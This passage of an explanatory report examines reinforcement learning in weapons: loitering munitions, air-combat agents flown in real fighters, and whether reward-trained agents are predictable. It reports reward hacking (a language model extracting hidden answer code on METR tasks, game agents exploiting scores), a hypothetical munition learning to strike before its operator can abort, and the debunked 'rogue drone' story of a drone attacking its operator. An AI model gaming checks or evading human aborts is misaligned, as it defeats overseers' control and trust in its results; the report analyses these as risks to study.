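In *Research on UAV Anti-UAV Strategies Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Gong and colleagues trained a pursuing drone in simulation with PPO. They report that it learned a stable strategy after about 5 million steps and generalized well to scenarios it had not seen. They designed a dense reward to guide the agent to chase its target from behind, so that tactic was at least partly their choice.

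### What the simulations leave out

The abstracts of the Korean and Beihang studies do not mention uncertain identification, civilians, jamming, changed orders or an operator who might call off the strike. These omissions are reasonable in early research on flight control, but they limit what the results imply about a weapon.

Uncertain identification and the presence of civilians matter most in the places for which manufacturers market these munitions. Of the 24 types that Bode and Watts catalogued, 18 are marketed as suitable for populated urban areas, and 14 can carry a fragmentation warhead designed for use against people. In a simulation that contains only a target and obstacles, a parked bus would be treated as another obstacle. An agent rewarded for reaching the target would have no reason to hold back if someone were standing beside the target. Neither more accurate flying nor more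 training with the same reward would solve this problem.

Jamming is the main military argument for giving these weapons more autonomy. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes how electronic warfare in Ukraine can cut off satellite navigation and the link to the operator, after which onboard software may take over. One expert warns that an error during a 200-kilometer flight without supervision could endanger friendly forces or civilians. A simulator that always gives the agent its exact position can't test whether losing satellite navigation would lead to such an error.

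If the target's position is one of the policy's inputs, the operator can change the target relatively easily during the flight by replacing that input. An agent that has learned to reach only one fixed target would need retraining.

Calling off a strike is harder to handle. Designers can keep the abort command outside the policy, so that it overrides the agent and the agent doesn't have to learn to obey it. But if aborts also occur during training and count as failures, a policy would get more reward by reaching the target before the operator could react, which nobody intended. Removing aborted flights from the training data would avoid the direct penalty, but a developer would first have to notice the problem.

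### Human control over existing munitions

Bode and Watts compiled their catalogue in April 2023 from manufacturers' brochures, government releases, news reports and other public material. It covers 24 munitions from ten countries. At least three of the munitions were canceled or apparently never won enough orders for mass production. All 24 appear to have some automated navigation, and descriptions of at least eight mention software for recognizing targets or objects.

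Manufacturers describe most of these weapons as having a human in the loop, an operator who inspects and approves each target before a strike. Most also have an abort function, which can be used if, for example, a civilian enters the area. Bode and Watts conclude that direct human control over each strike is a widely accepted principle, at least in how companies describe their products.

They also argue that many of the munitions have a latent ability to find and strike targets without human approval. If so, the human role depends partly on software settings and rules of engagement that outsiders can't check. Officials at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, have said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission pretty much exists already.

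Approval can also become a formality, because operators near the front work under stress and people tend to trust an automated system's suggestions too readily. The maker of Poland's Warmate claims one operator can control up to ten at once. If all ten found a target within the same minute, the operator would have six seconds to assess each one.

Bode and Watts's concern about area is more debatable. The munitions they catalogued for use against people and armored vehicles have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometers, so a strike could fall anywhere within a circle of up to about 7,900 square kilometers. They compare this uncertainty to the wide-area effects of inaccurate explosive weapons. The comparison fits best when a munition selects its own target anywhere in range. If an operator confines the search to a small area or chooses the target on video, the location of the strike is much easier to predict.

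Public sources may misstate a weapon's autonomy because companies have reasons to exaggerate it when selling the weapon and to play it down before the United Nations. The figure of eight munitions with recognition software could therefore be too high or too low, and a capability described in a brochure may never have been used in combat.

### Learned functions in current weapons

Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the 24 munitions, Turkey's Kargu-2 and Russia's Lancet-3. They do not list the Lancet-3 among the eight with recognition software, which suggests that these terms are applied loosely in the available descriptions. The Kargu-2's manufacturer, STM, had advertised machine learning and image processing for strikes on fixed and moving targets. After reports that the weapon might have attacked people in Libya without supervision, the company's chief executive said its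 AI was mostly for navigation. Neither description includes the training method.

The count of two is now a poor guide to how common AI is. In January 2026, a loitering munition from BAE Systems Bofors found several objects on a Swedish test range, ranked an armored engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, people had set the mission's limits, and a pilot was on standby but did not intervene.

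The AI came from the Swedish startup Scaleout Systems. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that a separate Scaleout strike demonstration used YOLOv8 Nano, a small object-detection model. Such models are usually trained with supervised learning. Neither article explains how the software in the January test ranked the objects. A priority list written by people would have been enough, though a learned policy could have produced the same ranking.

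Scaleout also uses federated learning, in which several devices train on their own data and share the resulting updates. A recognition model could therefore keep changing after a military receives it, and these updates don't require a reward.

Evidence from combat also concerns recognition. A Russian drone strike killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. According to a New York Times investigation relayed in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, operators directed the drone toward the station and AI then selected a specific target, believed to be propane tanks. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators drew this conclusion from wreckage containing an Nvidia computer and software that appeared to use visual recognition.

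An expert quoted by UNN sees AI target recognition in practically every video that Ukrainian drone units release of long-range strikes on Russian logistics. Military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes software that compares camera images with stored examples and steers toward a match, but nothing in his description requires reinforcement learning.

Companies disclose even less about products still in development. Israel National News' *Israel's loitering munition waits to strike, now with a NATO connection* reports that UVision will add navigation and other autonomy software from the Estonian company LendurAI to its munitions for an unnamed NATO country. The companies haven't identified the munition, and the report doesn't cover how LendurAI trains its software. In Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*, the president of the American company Shield AI claims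 that munitions assisted by its Hivemind software hit their targets at least 75 percent of the time in real conflicts. This figure comes from the seller, and judging how much the software helped would require a hit rate for the same munitions flying without it.

None of these accounts documents reinforcement learning in a loitering munition. There may be little reason to use it for many missions, since conventional software can already fly a munition to a set of coordinates and keep it circling there. Reinforcement learning could be more useful among dense obstacles or against an evading aircraft, the problems that the Korean and Beihang groups simulated. Some manufacturers may use it without disclosing it. Examining wreckage might not reveal this, because a network's weights don't normally show whether it was trained with rewards or on recordings of human pilots.

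## Which of these agents have left the simulator?

Since December 2022, several air-combat agents have flown real fighter jets in the United States and Sweden. In the best-documented flights, the weapons were simulated and a pilot on board could take over. Most of these flights tested whether an agent would fly the jet safely and as expected, and the organizers have published very little about how well the agents fought.

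### Why simulated skill may not transfer

A simulator can be wrong about how the aircraft flies, what its sensors detect, how long commands take to act and what an opponent will do. Its flight model may be least accurate in the violent maneuvers that often decide a fight. It may give the agent a target's exact position when a real radar would give a noisy one or briefly lose the target. It may also omit the delay between a command and the aircraft's response. PHANG-MAN chose 50 actions a second, so if a real jet took a tenth of a second to respond, the agent would choose about five more actions before it saw the effect of the first. An agent trained without this delay may keep correcting an error after it has already sent enough commands to fix it, which makes the aircraft wobble.

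Training also tends to favor maneuvers whose win rates the simulator overestimates. Suppose ten maneuvers would each win half of real air fights, and the simulator's win rate for each is off by a random amount of up to ten percentage points in either direction. The simulator is right on average, but training favors the maneuver that wins most often in simulation, which will typically win about 58 percent of simulated fights and still only 50 percent of real ones. The OneSAF agent that withdrew and fired from far away may have benefited from a larger error of the same kind.

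One response is randomized simulation (domain randomization). Designers vary factors such as the aircraft's weight, drag, delays and sensor noise from one engagement to the next, so a maneuver that depends on one mistaken value often fails in training. In the example above, redrawing the errors for every engagement would make them average out, and no maneuver would look better than it is. But designers can only vary what they have thought to model. A very wide range can also make a policy too cautious, because it has to work for both the most sluggish and the most agile versions of the aircraft.

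The other common response is to test in stages. Developers start in a simple, fast simulator, move the better agents to more accurate ones, and only then put them in an aircraft, beginning with the less dangerous maneuvers. At each stage they can compare the results with the previous stage's predictions. This can reveal simulator errors that nobody thought to cover through randomization, but only under the conditions they fly in.

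The table lists the main tests on real aircraft.

| Test | What the software controlled | Who could take over | What was simulated | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Combat Evolution, X-62A, 2022–23 | Maneuvers in dogfights | Safety pilots on board | Weapons, and at first the opponents | Reinforcement learning documented for one developer |
| Centaur, Gripen E, 2025 | Maneuvers beyond visual range, plus firing cues to the pilot | Pilot on board | Weapons | Documented reinforcement learning |
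| Have Remy, X-62A, 2025 | Maneuvers to evade a missile | Two-person crew | Missile | Unspecified AI |
| VENOM F-16, July 2026 | Flight | Pilot on board | Not disclosed | Unspecified AI |
| YFQ-44A missile shot, July 2026 | Flight and the launch sequence | Remote operator | Target | Probably conventional automation |

### Dogfights in the X-62A

Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the DARPA program behind the AlphaDogfight Trials, first put agents in a real jet in December 2022, using the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied the agents, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The agents flew against simulated opponents. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports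 12 flights that month, which also included Air Force Research Laboratory agents in simulated fights beyond visual range.

Ryan Hefron, who managed the program, reported no major issues but some differences from the simulation results. DARPA does not say how large they were. The program skipped a planned stage of flying smaller aircraft first, which Hefron said saved a year or more. Having a safety pilot on board made the shortcut easier to justify.

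In September 2023 an agent flew the X-62A against a human pilot in another F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team started with defensive maneuvers and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, which is good evidence that the agents could fly close to another aircraft without endangering it, although Kohler doesn't give the number of engagements.

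Officials withheld the win-loss ratio for national security reasons, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), so it is not known who won. Hefron said the main purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely. James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force's test pilot school, wanted to know whether an agent achieved the objectives of a dogfight while obeying the safety and ethical norms that human pilots learn. The public results therefore don't show whether the 5–0 win over a human pilot in a simulator in 2020 has been repeated in flight.

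The agents also kept changing. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights and could switch between versions of an agent in the air. This is a fast way to fix problems, but a safety record built up over many versions is weaker evidence that any one version is safe.

The X-62A flights left out much of what makes air combat uncertain. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft, points out that they did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries, so the agents didn't have to find an opponent that was trying to hide. Raytheon has a contract to add a radar to the aircraft, which would allow harder tests.

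Official accounts of ACE refer to machine learning without naming the method. The clearest evidence is in *Autonomy for the World*, where Shield AI describes using reinforcement learning "where appropriate" for its X-62A agents. This confirms that one developer used it, but doesn't show for which decisions, and neither Kohler nor Defense One identifies whose agent fought the human pilot. Some later X-62A flights had no AI pilot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes how a human flew the jet in September 2024 to test software that enforces safety limits.

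### Evading a simulated missile

Have Remy, a 2025 project run by test pilot school students with Lockheed Martin, focused more narrowly on the sim-to-real gap. Aerospace America gives the fullest account. Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and trained them in simplified, randomized simulations of missile attacks. The best performers moved on to more accurate simulators. In the last of these, the students sat in the cockpit and watched the maneuvers they were about to experience in the air. At least five agents reached the final stage, which consisted of about six flights in the fall of 2025.

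The crew took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. The agent maneuvered against a simulated missile. The crew took back control once the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. The flights included more than 100 test points, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026).

Participants wanted to know whether the agents would fly the real jet as they had flown the simulated one, and they agreed that the agents did. They said they were not measuring how often the agents escaped, since escape was impossible in some scenarios. Lockheed Martin calls the transfer robust, but neither account gives a figure for how closely the flights matched or a threshold the agents had to meet.

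An agent can behave as it did in the simulator and still surprise a pilot. Most of the maneuvers were familiar, such as rolling upside down and pulling. But in one case an agent that needed to turn left banked right and pushed the nose down relative to the cockpit, which lifted the crew out of their seats. By the project's measure, the flight was still a success if the agent had done the same in simulation.

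Picking the best of dozens of agents by their simulated results may have introduced the bias described earlier, because it favors any that happen to benefit from the simulator's errors. Running the agents in several simulators reduces this problem if the simulators make different errors, and the flights were a further check.

Defense One (2026) reported that the onboard AI detected the missile, but the missile was simulated, so the test couldn't establish whether the jet's sensors would have detected a real one. Lockheed Martin describes billions of simulated missions, which would fit reinforcement learning very well, though neither the company nor Aerospace America names the method.

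### VENOM

The X-62A is a single aircraft, but VENOM, a joint project of DARPA and the Air Force, converts standard F-16s into a small fleet of test aircraft that an AI agent can fly. The first began flying in June 2026 to check that the modified jet was safe, and an agent controlled it in July, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026). The pilot on board can change between human and AI control with a switch.

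DARPA (2026) emphasizes that the conversion leaves the F-16's core software unchanged. The announcement describes no opponent, weapon or combat task, gives no results, and doesn't explain how the agent learned. The July flights are therefore evidence that the equipment works, which matters for later research, but they reveal little about the agent's skill.

DARPA plans to use the fleet in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements program, which is to test several agents in the air together, with an emphasis on combat beyond visual range. The program's name isn't evidence that the agents are trained with reinforcement learning. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* lists incomplete observations and conditions that change over time among the problems the program will study. Valpiani, by then DARPA's program manager, said that many hard questions remain about how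 combat AI will perform and whether people can trust it in the confusion of war.

### Flight tests in Sweden, and the Chinese research

The clearest documented case of reinforcement learning in a real fighter is Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing that flew in a Swedish Gripen E over the Baltic Sea on May 28 and June 3, 2025. Helsing (2025) states that the agent learned through self-play and had full control of the aircraft's maneuvers, though a safety pilot could take over at any time. The agent also told the pilot when to fire.

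Centaur used data from the Gripen's own sensors, so the test covered part of what the X-62A flights had left out. Its opponent was a crewed Gripen D. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that the companies varied the aircraft's starting distance, speed and angle. An early-warning aircraft supplied both sides with additional data, but in some scenarios the testers switched off the command-and-control data to test the agent without it. The companies haven't published a win rate.

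Accounts differ on how much of this happened in the air. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first* says the first two flights were conducted via a simulator and that a pilot followed the agent's commands in the third. If so, the trial tested Centaur's tactical advice more than its ability to fly a jet. Helsing's description is more direct, and TWZ's agrees with it, although TWZ relied heavily on what the companies told reporters.

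Helsing's vice president for AI, Antoine Bordes, estimated that the agent on the third flight had the equivalent of about 50 years of pilot experience, gathered in a few hours. That much practice doesn't make the simulator more accurate, and an agent could spend all of it learning to exploit the same error in the simulator.

Centaur later beat two experienced pilots several times in a simulator at a demonstration for a German government minister, according to dpa-AFX's *Helsing-Drohnenjet schlägt im Simulator echte Piloten*. Helsing is also developing an uncrewed jet for Centaur to fly, with a first flight planned for 2027.

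Saab, which makes the Gripen, has since flown its own agents in combat scenarios beyond visual range. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* reports that the agents controlled the aircraft and had trained in simulation against defined objectives. That could describe reinforcement learning, but Dagens PS's *Saab* relays a company statement that the agents use "various techniques", which leaves their training method unspecified.

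The Chinese air-combat studies described earlier all report simulated engagements, and none gives results from a real aircraft. This is weak evidence of what China's military has flown, since it may not publish its flight tests.

### The July 2026 missile shot

On July 15, 2026, the US Air Force announced that the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet from the American company Anduril, had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The jet belongs to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, which is developing semi-autonomous aircraft to accompany crewed fighters. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that an Air Force spokesperson described the missile as inert. Some coverage called it live.

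The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) states that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon, but that the aircraft can carry out the launch sequence by itself within limits the operator sets. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) adds that a supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire in the test, while Anduril's Lattice software located the target and calculated an intercept course. Because the target was digital, Lattice must have relied at least partly on simulated data.

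None of these accounts mentions a learned policy. Ordinary software can fly an intercept course and launch a missile on command, so the shot is best classed as conventional automation unless Anduril or the Air Force discloses otherwise. The same applies to a second uncrewed type, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, which fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay in November 2026. Rogoway (2026) notes in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that Turkey and Australia have carried out similar firings.

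The human authorization does not indicate how the system was trained, since Centaur, a learned agent, also left the decision to fire to its pilot.

### Assignment and munition-control agents

The assignment studies described earlier tested their learned systems only in simulators or, in one case, a commercial video game.

An assignment agent doesn't fly anything, so errors in a simulator's flight model affect it mainly through the chance that an interceptor hits. These errors can still change the best plan. In the earlier example with threats worth 10 and 6, the best plan sent interceptor A to the second threat because it had a 70 percent chance of stopping it. If the real chance were 40 percent, that plan would leave an expected damage of 7.6, while another plan would leave 6.8. Measuring the real chance is expensive because it would take about 80 firings to estimate a 70 percent hit rate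 to within ten percentage points, and the result would apply only to similar targets and conditions.

The Korean and Beihang agents for loitering munitions also remained in simulation. The BAE Systems Bofors munition was tested outside the simulator in Sweden in January 2026, but its type of AI is unspecified.

Safety is less of an obstacle here than for fighters. A small drone without a warhead costs far less than an F-16 and carries no crew, so researchers could fly it around real obstacles hundreds of times and count the crashes. The four-legged robot that learned to walk in simulation has crossed real stairs and gravel. A similar trial for a munition-control agent would provide the crash rate that the Korean studies lack, and would replace Raycast's exact distances with measurements from the drone's own sensors.

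## Does learning from reward make a weapon's behavior unpredictable?

In the Have Remy flights, an agent flew a real jet just as it had flown the simulated one and still surprised the crew. Learning from reward makes such surprises more likely because designers specify the result they want and the agent finds its own way to achieve it. Whether that makes a weapon unpredictable depends on what people need to predict and how much they can find out about the agent after training.

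### Three kinds of predictability

A policy is repeatable if the same input always produces the same action. This is the easiest kind of predictability to achieve, at least after developers freeze the weights. Many policies assign a probability to each action and pick one at random according to those probabilities, but developers can make the finished agent always take the most probable action. Hardware can also cause small differences, as it apparently did with PHANG-MAN.

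Repeatability helps investigators reconstruct an accident, but real sensors almost never produce exactly the same input twice. Operators need to foresee what an agent will do in situations new to it, where even a frozen policy can surprise them. In *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition*, Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues (2022) at the US Army Research Laboratory trained three pursuers and an evader together in a flat, empty simulated arena. They then froze the evader's policy and replaced the pursuers with scripted ones that headed either straight for the evader or for a point where they could intercept it.

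The evader responded by circling in two patterns, both very different from its movements against the pursuers it had trained with. The new behavior worked. Over 1,000 test episodes per team, the scripted pursuers collided with the evader between 144 and 1,377 times, compared with 99,700 times for the trained pursuers. The scripted teams didn't coordinate, which probably explains part of the gap. But nobody had programmed the circling or changed the evader's weights, and it appeared only when the evader faced a new opponent.

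Commanders also need to foresee a weapon's effects, which can be hard even when its actions are predictable. Anyone who has the Harpy loitering munition's list of radar signals can predict what kind of radar it will attack, but the commander who launches it may not know which radar it will find, when it will strike or who will be nearby. In the Have Remy flights, by contrast, some maneuvers were strange, but the possible consequences were limited because the missile was simulated and the crew could take over.

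In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes technical from operational predictability. As Bode and Watts summarize it, technical predictability is a system's ability to perform a task as accurately and reliably as it did in testing or earlier use, and operational predictability is how well people can anticipate its individual actions. Operational predictability tends to fall as the task and environment become more complex and as more systems interact. Holland Michel warns that a learning-based system may reach its goals in ways that are not logical or reasonable by human standards.

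*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a later summary of UNIDIR's research, adds that predictability depends partly on the surroundings and partly on how well the people involved understand the system, so it can't be measured in the same way everywhere. A munition that is predictable to its developers over a test range could therefore be unpredictable to a new operator over a town.

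Understandability is different from predictability. An operator may know from long experience that an agent always breaks left under fire without knowing why. The operator can then predict the agent's behavior while conditions stay the same, but has little basis for judging whether it will continue when conditions change.

### The argument from the reward

The argument that reward-trained agents are unpredictable has three premises and a conclusion:

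1. The reward scores results, not the behavior that produces them.
2. Different policies can earn the same score.
3. Training settles on one of these policies for reasons the designers never stated.
4. The designers' specification therefore doesn't determine how the agent will behave.

The first premise applies best to sparse rewards. The aerobatics agents at Turkish Aerospace earned reward for matching a reference flight at every moment, which left them little freedom. Most combat rewards fall between these two extremes.

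Different behaviors can earn the same average reward. With the win-loss-draw reward from Zhang's missile experiments, an agent that wins half its fights and loses the other half averages 0, the same as one that always draws. Over 100 fights, the first agent loses 50 aircraft and the second loses none. Scoring a draw as −0.2 would break this tie, but an agent that always draws would then earn the same as one that wins 40 percent of its fights and loses 60 percent. Even two agents with identical results may fly very differently.

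Situations that never come up in training are a more serious source of ties between policies. They don't affect the return, so two policies that behave identically in training get the same score even if they differ everywhere else.

The third premise is also well supported. The policy that training produces depends partly on the network's random starting weights, the engagements it happens to train on, and which solution is easiest for that kind of network to learn. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work in which teams of agents trained separately under identical conditions behaved in a variety of ways.

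The conclusion follows, but it is weaker than it sounds. A written requirement such as "protect the ship from missiles" doesn't determine how ordinary software will behave either, because programmers could meet it in many ways. But programmers write down the rule they choose, so other people can read it, whereas a trained network's rule is spread across its weights and can't be read in the same way. The argument shows that people can't foresee the agent's behavior only if examining and testing the finished policy can't make up for what the reward doesn't specify. Most of the disagreement is about whether it can.

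Supervised learning has a similar gap, because labels cover only the training examples. Reinforcement learning adds to it by letting the agent discover courses of action that the designers never considered.

### Specification gaming

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2016 case in which researchers trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The reward was the game's score, which includes points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet its average score was 20 percent higher than human players'.

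In simulated battles based on the video game StarCraft II, designers rewarded a team of agents for damaging the enemy's health or shields. Some enemy units had shields that recovered over time, so the agents learned to leave these units alive, let the shields recover and damage them again.

If an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, destroying it before the shield recharges earns a reward of 150. Stripping the shield four times, letting it recharge in between, earns 200 and leaves the enemy alive to be attacked again. After the designers fixed this exploit, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

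An agent rewarded for intermediate successes can also end up pursuing those instead of the mission. In a 2021 contest based on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters instead of trying to complete the game. Möbius and colleagues warned about a similar military problem, in which units rewarded only for eliminating enemies neglect their objectives.

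Some combat researchers close loopholes in advance. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) rewards its agent for success only if a missile brings down the opponent, not if the agent rams it. It also rewards the agent for getting closer, so ramming might otherwise have been an easy way to win. This approach works only for loopholes that designers think of, and recovering shields apparently hadn't occurred to the StarCraft II designers.

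*Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites a formal definition that calls a reward function hackable if optimizing it can reduce the true reward, meaning success at what the designers want. It considers most practical reward functions hackable to some degree, and advises developers to record the real results separately from the training reward. Those records would immediately reveal a boat that scores highly but never finishes a race. Such gaming surprises developers, but they have a good chance of catching it before a weapon reaches its operators.

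People can misjudge a system's behavior even when they watch it closely. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, people compared video clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the one that looked closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping the object. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. PHANG-MAN's designers also relied on experts who watched playbacks. Those experts would notice an obviously pointless maneuver but might miss one that only looked sound.

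Some loopholes can pass every check in the simulator. An agent that exploits a simulator error, as the OneSAF agent may have done, wins in the simulation, so recording the simulated outcomes separately from the reward would not expose the exploit.

### Goal misgeneralization

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In goal misgeneralization, it stays competent in new conditions but pursues something that matched the intended goal only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right end of the level.

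The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. In training, moving right and getting the coin had earned the same reward, and moving right was apparently easier to learn.

A success rate alone can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that its trained agent still got the coin in 59 percent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. The paper suggests that the difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

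In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. The reward gave no basis for preferring color to shape, because the goal in training was always both yellow and a line.

The same ambiguity could be deadly in air defense. A simulator might contain only attacking missiles, which are fast and don't identify themselves, and friendly helicopters, which are slow and do. An agent could earn a perfect score by learning to engage either fast objects or objects that don't identify themselves. The table shows what each policy would do.

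| Object | In training? | "Engage fast objects" | "Engage objects that do not identify themselves" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking missile | Yes | Fires | Fires |
| Friendly helicopter | Yes | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| Airliner identifying itself | No | **Fires** | Holds fire |
| Light aircraft with a broken transponder | No | Holds fire | **Fires** |

No number of tests with missiles and helicopters would show which policy the agent had learned. Adding airliners to the training would probably help. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But the light aircraft would still be in danger, because an agent that fires at everything that doesn't identify itself would still earn a perfect score. More varied training fixes the confusions it covers, so designers have to anticipate them or vary conditions widely enough to include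 them by chance.

A real trained policy would be messier than either rule, and a real air-defense system would have other safeguards. The same error could also occur without learning from reward. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to supervised models' reliance on unreliable features, and a network trained on labeled radar tracks could also confuse speed with hostility.

Some researchers argue that misgeneralization may be more dangerous than ordinary incompetence because the agent keeps its skills. An air-defense agent that performs badly when it encounters an airliner may well miss it, but one that has learned to engage fast objects will aim at it accurately.

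### Opponents that look for weaknesses

Military systems face people who want them to fail. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested what such an opponent can do to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned through self-play. They stopped KataGo from learning further and trained a second program, called an adversarial policy, solely to beat it.

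The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It trained with 0.13 percent as much computing as KataGo and won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. The researchers then gave KataGo a hard-coded rule against such passes and repeated the attack.

The next adversary exploited a different weakness, luring KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones. It won all 1,048 games against the protected version playing without search, and 95.7 percent of 1,052 games when KataGo searched far enough to be much stronger than the best human players. It also won 72 percent of games against an unprotected KataGo that examined ten million positions per move. Yet both adversaries play Go so badly that human amateurs beat them.

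KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents gave little indication of how it would do against one that had studied it. Neither self-play nor additional training against the attack removed the weakness. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

An enemy who captured or bought a weapon could try something similar by running its policy in a simulator and searching for situations it handles badly. Repeatability would make this easier, since a situation that causes a blunder once should cause it again. But such attacks are easier to develop in Go, where exact rules make practice games identical to real ones. Against a weapon, the attacker would also need an accurate simulation of its sensors and flight, and aircraft that could get into the right position. Most win rates in the combat literature come from matches against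 opponents that had not trained to exploit the finished agent, so they don't measure this risk.

### Recent evidence from language models

Reward hacking has persisted as AI systems have improved. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 to estimate its time horizon. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

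METR's time horizon estimate depended heavily on how it counted cheating attempts. Counting them as failures gave 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

The lesson about measurement applies directly to combat agents, whose win rates can also change greatly depending on whether testers count ramming, leaving the area or exploiting a simulator error as a win. The finding about behavior applies less well because GPT-5.6 Sol can write code, inspect files and reason about how someone is testing it. A maneuver network that receives positions and speeds and sets a few controls has no comparable way to search for hidden answers. METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the result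 doesn't isolate the effect of training with rewards.

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of unexpected behavior across machine learning, and they argue that newer models can make the old failures worse. Their collection is good evidence that such behavior is widespread, but because they selected the cases for being surprising, it can't show how often an ordinary training run goes wrong.

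### The "rogue drone" story

The best-known military example is a simulation that never happened. At a London conference in May 2023, Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, seemed to describe a simulation in which a drone was assigned to destroy missile sites. When its human operator interfered, the drone killed the operator and cut the communications system. According to Undark's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, many people, including reporters, believed the story.

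The Air Force denied running any such simulation and called the story a thought experiment (Demarest, 2023, *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*). Hamilton also clarified that nobody had run it, though he still called the outcome plausible. The story is therefore not evidence that a trained agent has attacked its operator, or that one would.

The thought experiment in which a drone attacks its own operator describes specification gaming. The drone earns a reward for destroying targets, the operator's veto reduces that reward, and nothing in the reward protects the operator. For the drone to learn this behavior, the simulator would also have to include the operator as something it could attack, and the drone would have to try this during training and find that its score went up. A frozen policy that had never encountered an operator would have had no chance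 to learn the tactic.

The earlier example, in which a munition learns to strike before its operator can call it off, requires fewer assumptions. The agent wouldn't need any concept of an operator, because flying faster would earn it more reward.

### Rewarding curiosity

Designers can also reward an agent for encountering something new, an approach called curiosity-driven learning. Air University, the US Air Force's center for professional military education, has proposed this as a research question. It notes that most reinforcement learning relies on rewards that designers set in advance, for problems they have already identified. An agent that sought out new situations might cope better when a battle developed in ways nobody had planned for.

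Rewarding an agent for finding new things can also produce unintended behavior. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent for the game Pokémon Red that received a reward whenever the screen looked sufficiently different from anything it had seen before. The designer wanted it to explore the map, but it stayed in the starting town near moving water, flowers and passing characters, because their animations kept producing images different enough to earn the reward. Raising the threshold for what counted as new solved the problem. A drone with a similar reward might linger near smoke or moving trees for the same reason.

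A curiosity reward's effect on predictability depends on whether the agent learns from it only in training or also during missions. Yang, Shan and Zhang added one while training their dogfighting agent. Such a reward helps an agent explore, but has no further influence once developers freeze the policy. An agent that kept learning from curiosity during a mission would be much harder to predict, because its response to the same input could change from one day to the next, gradually making earlier tests less informative.

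### How much can people still predict?

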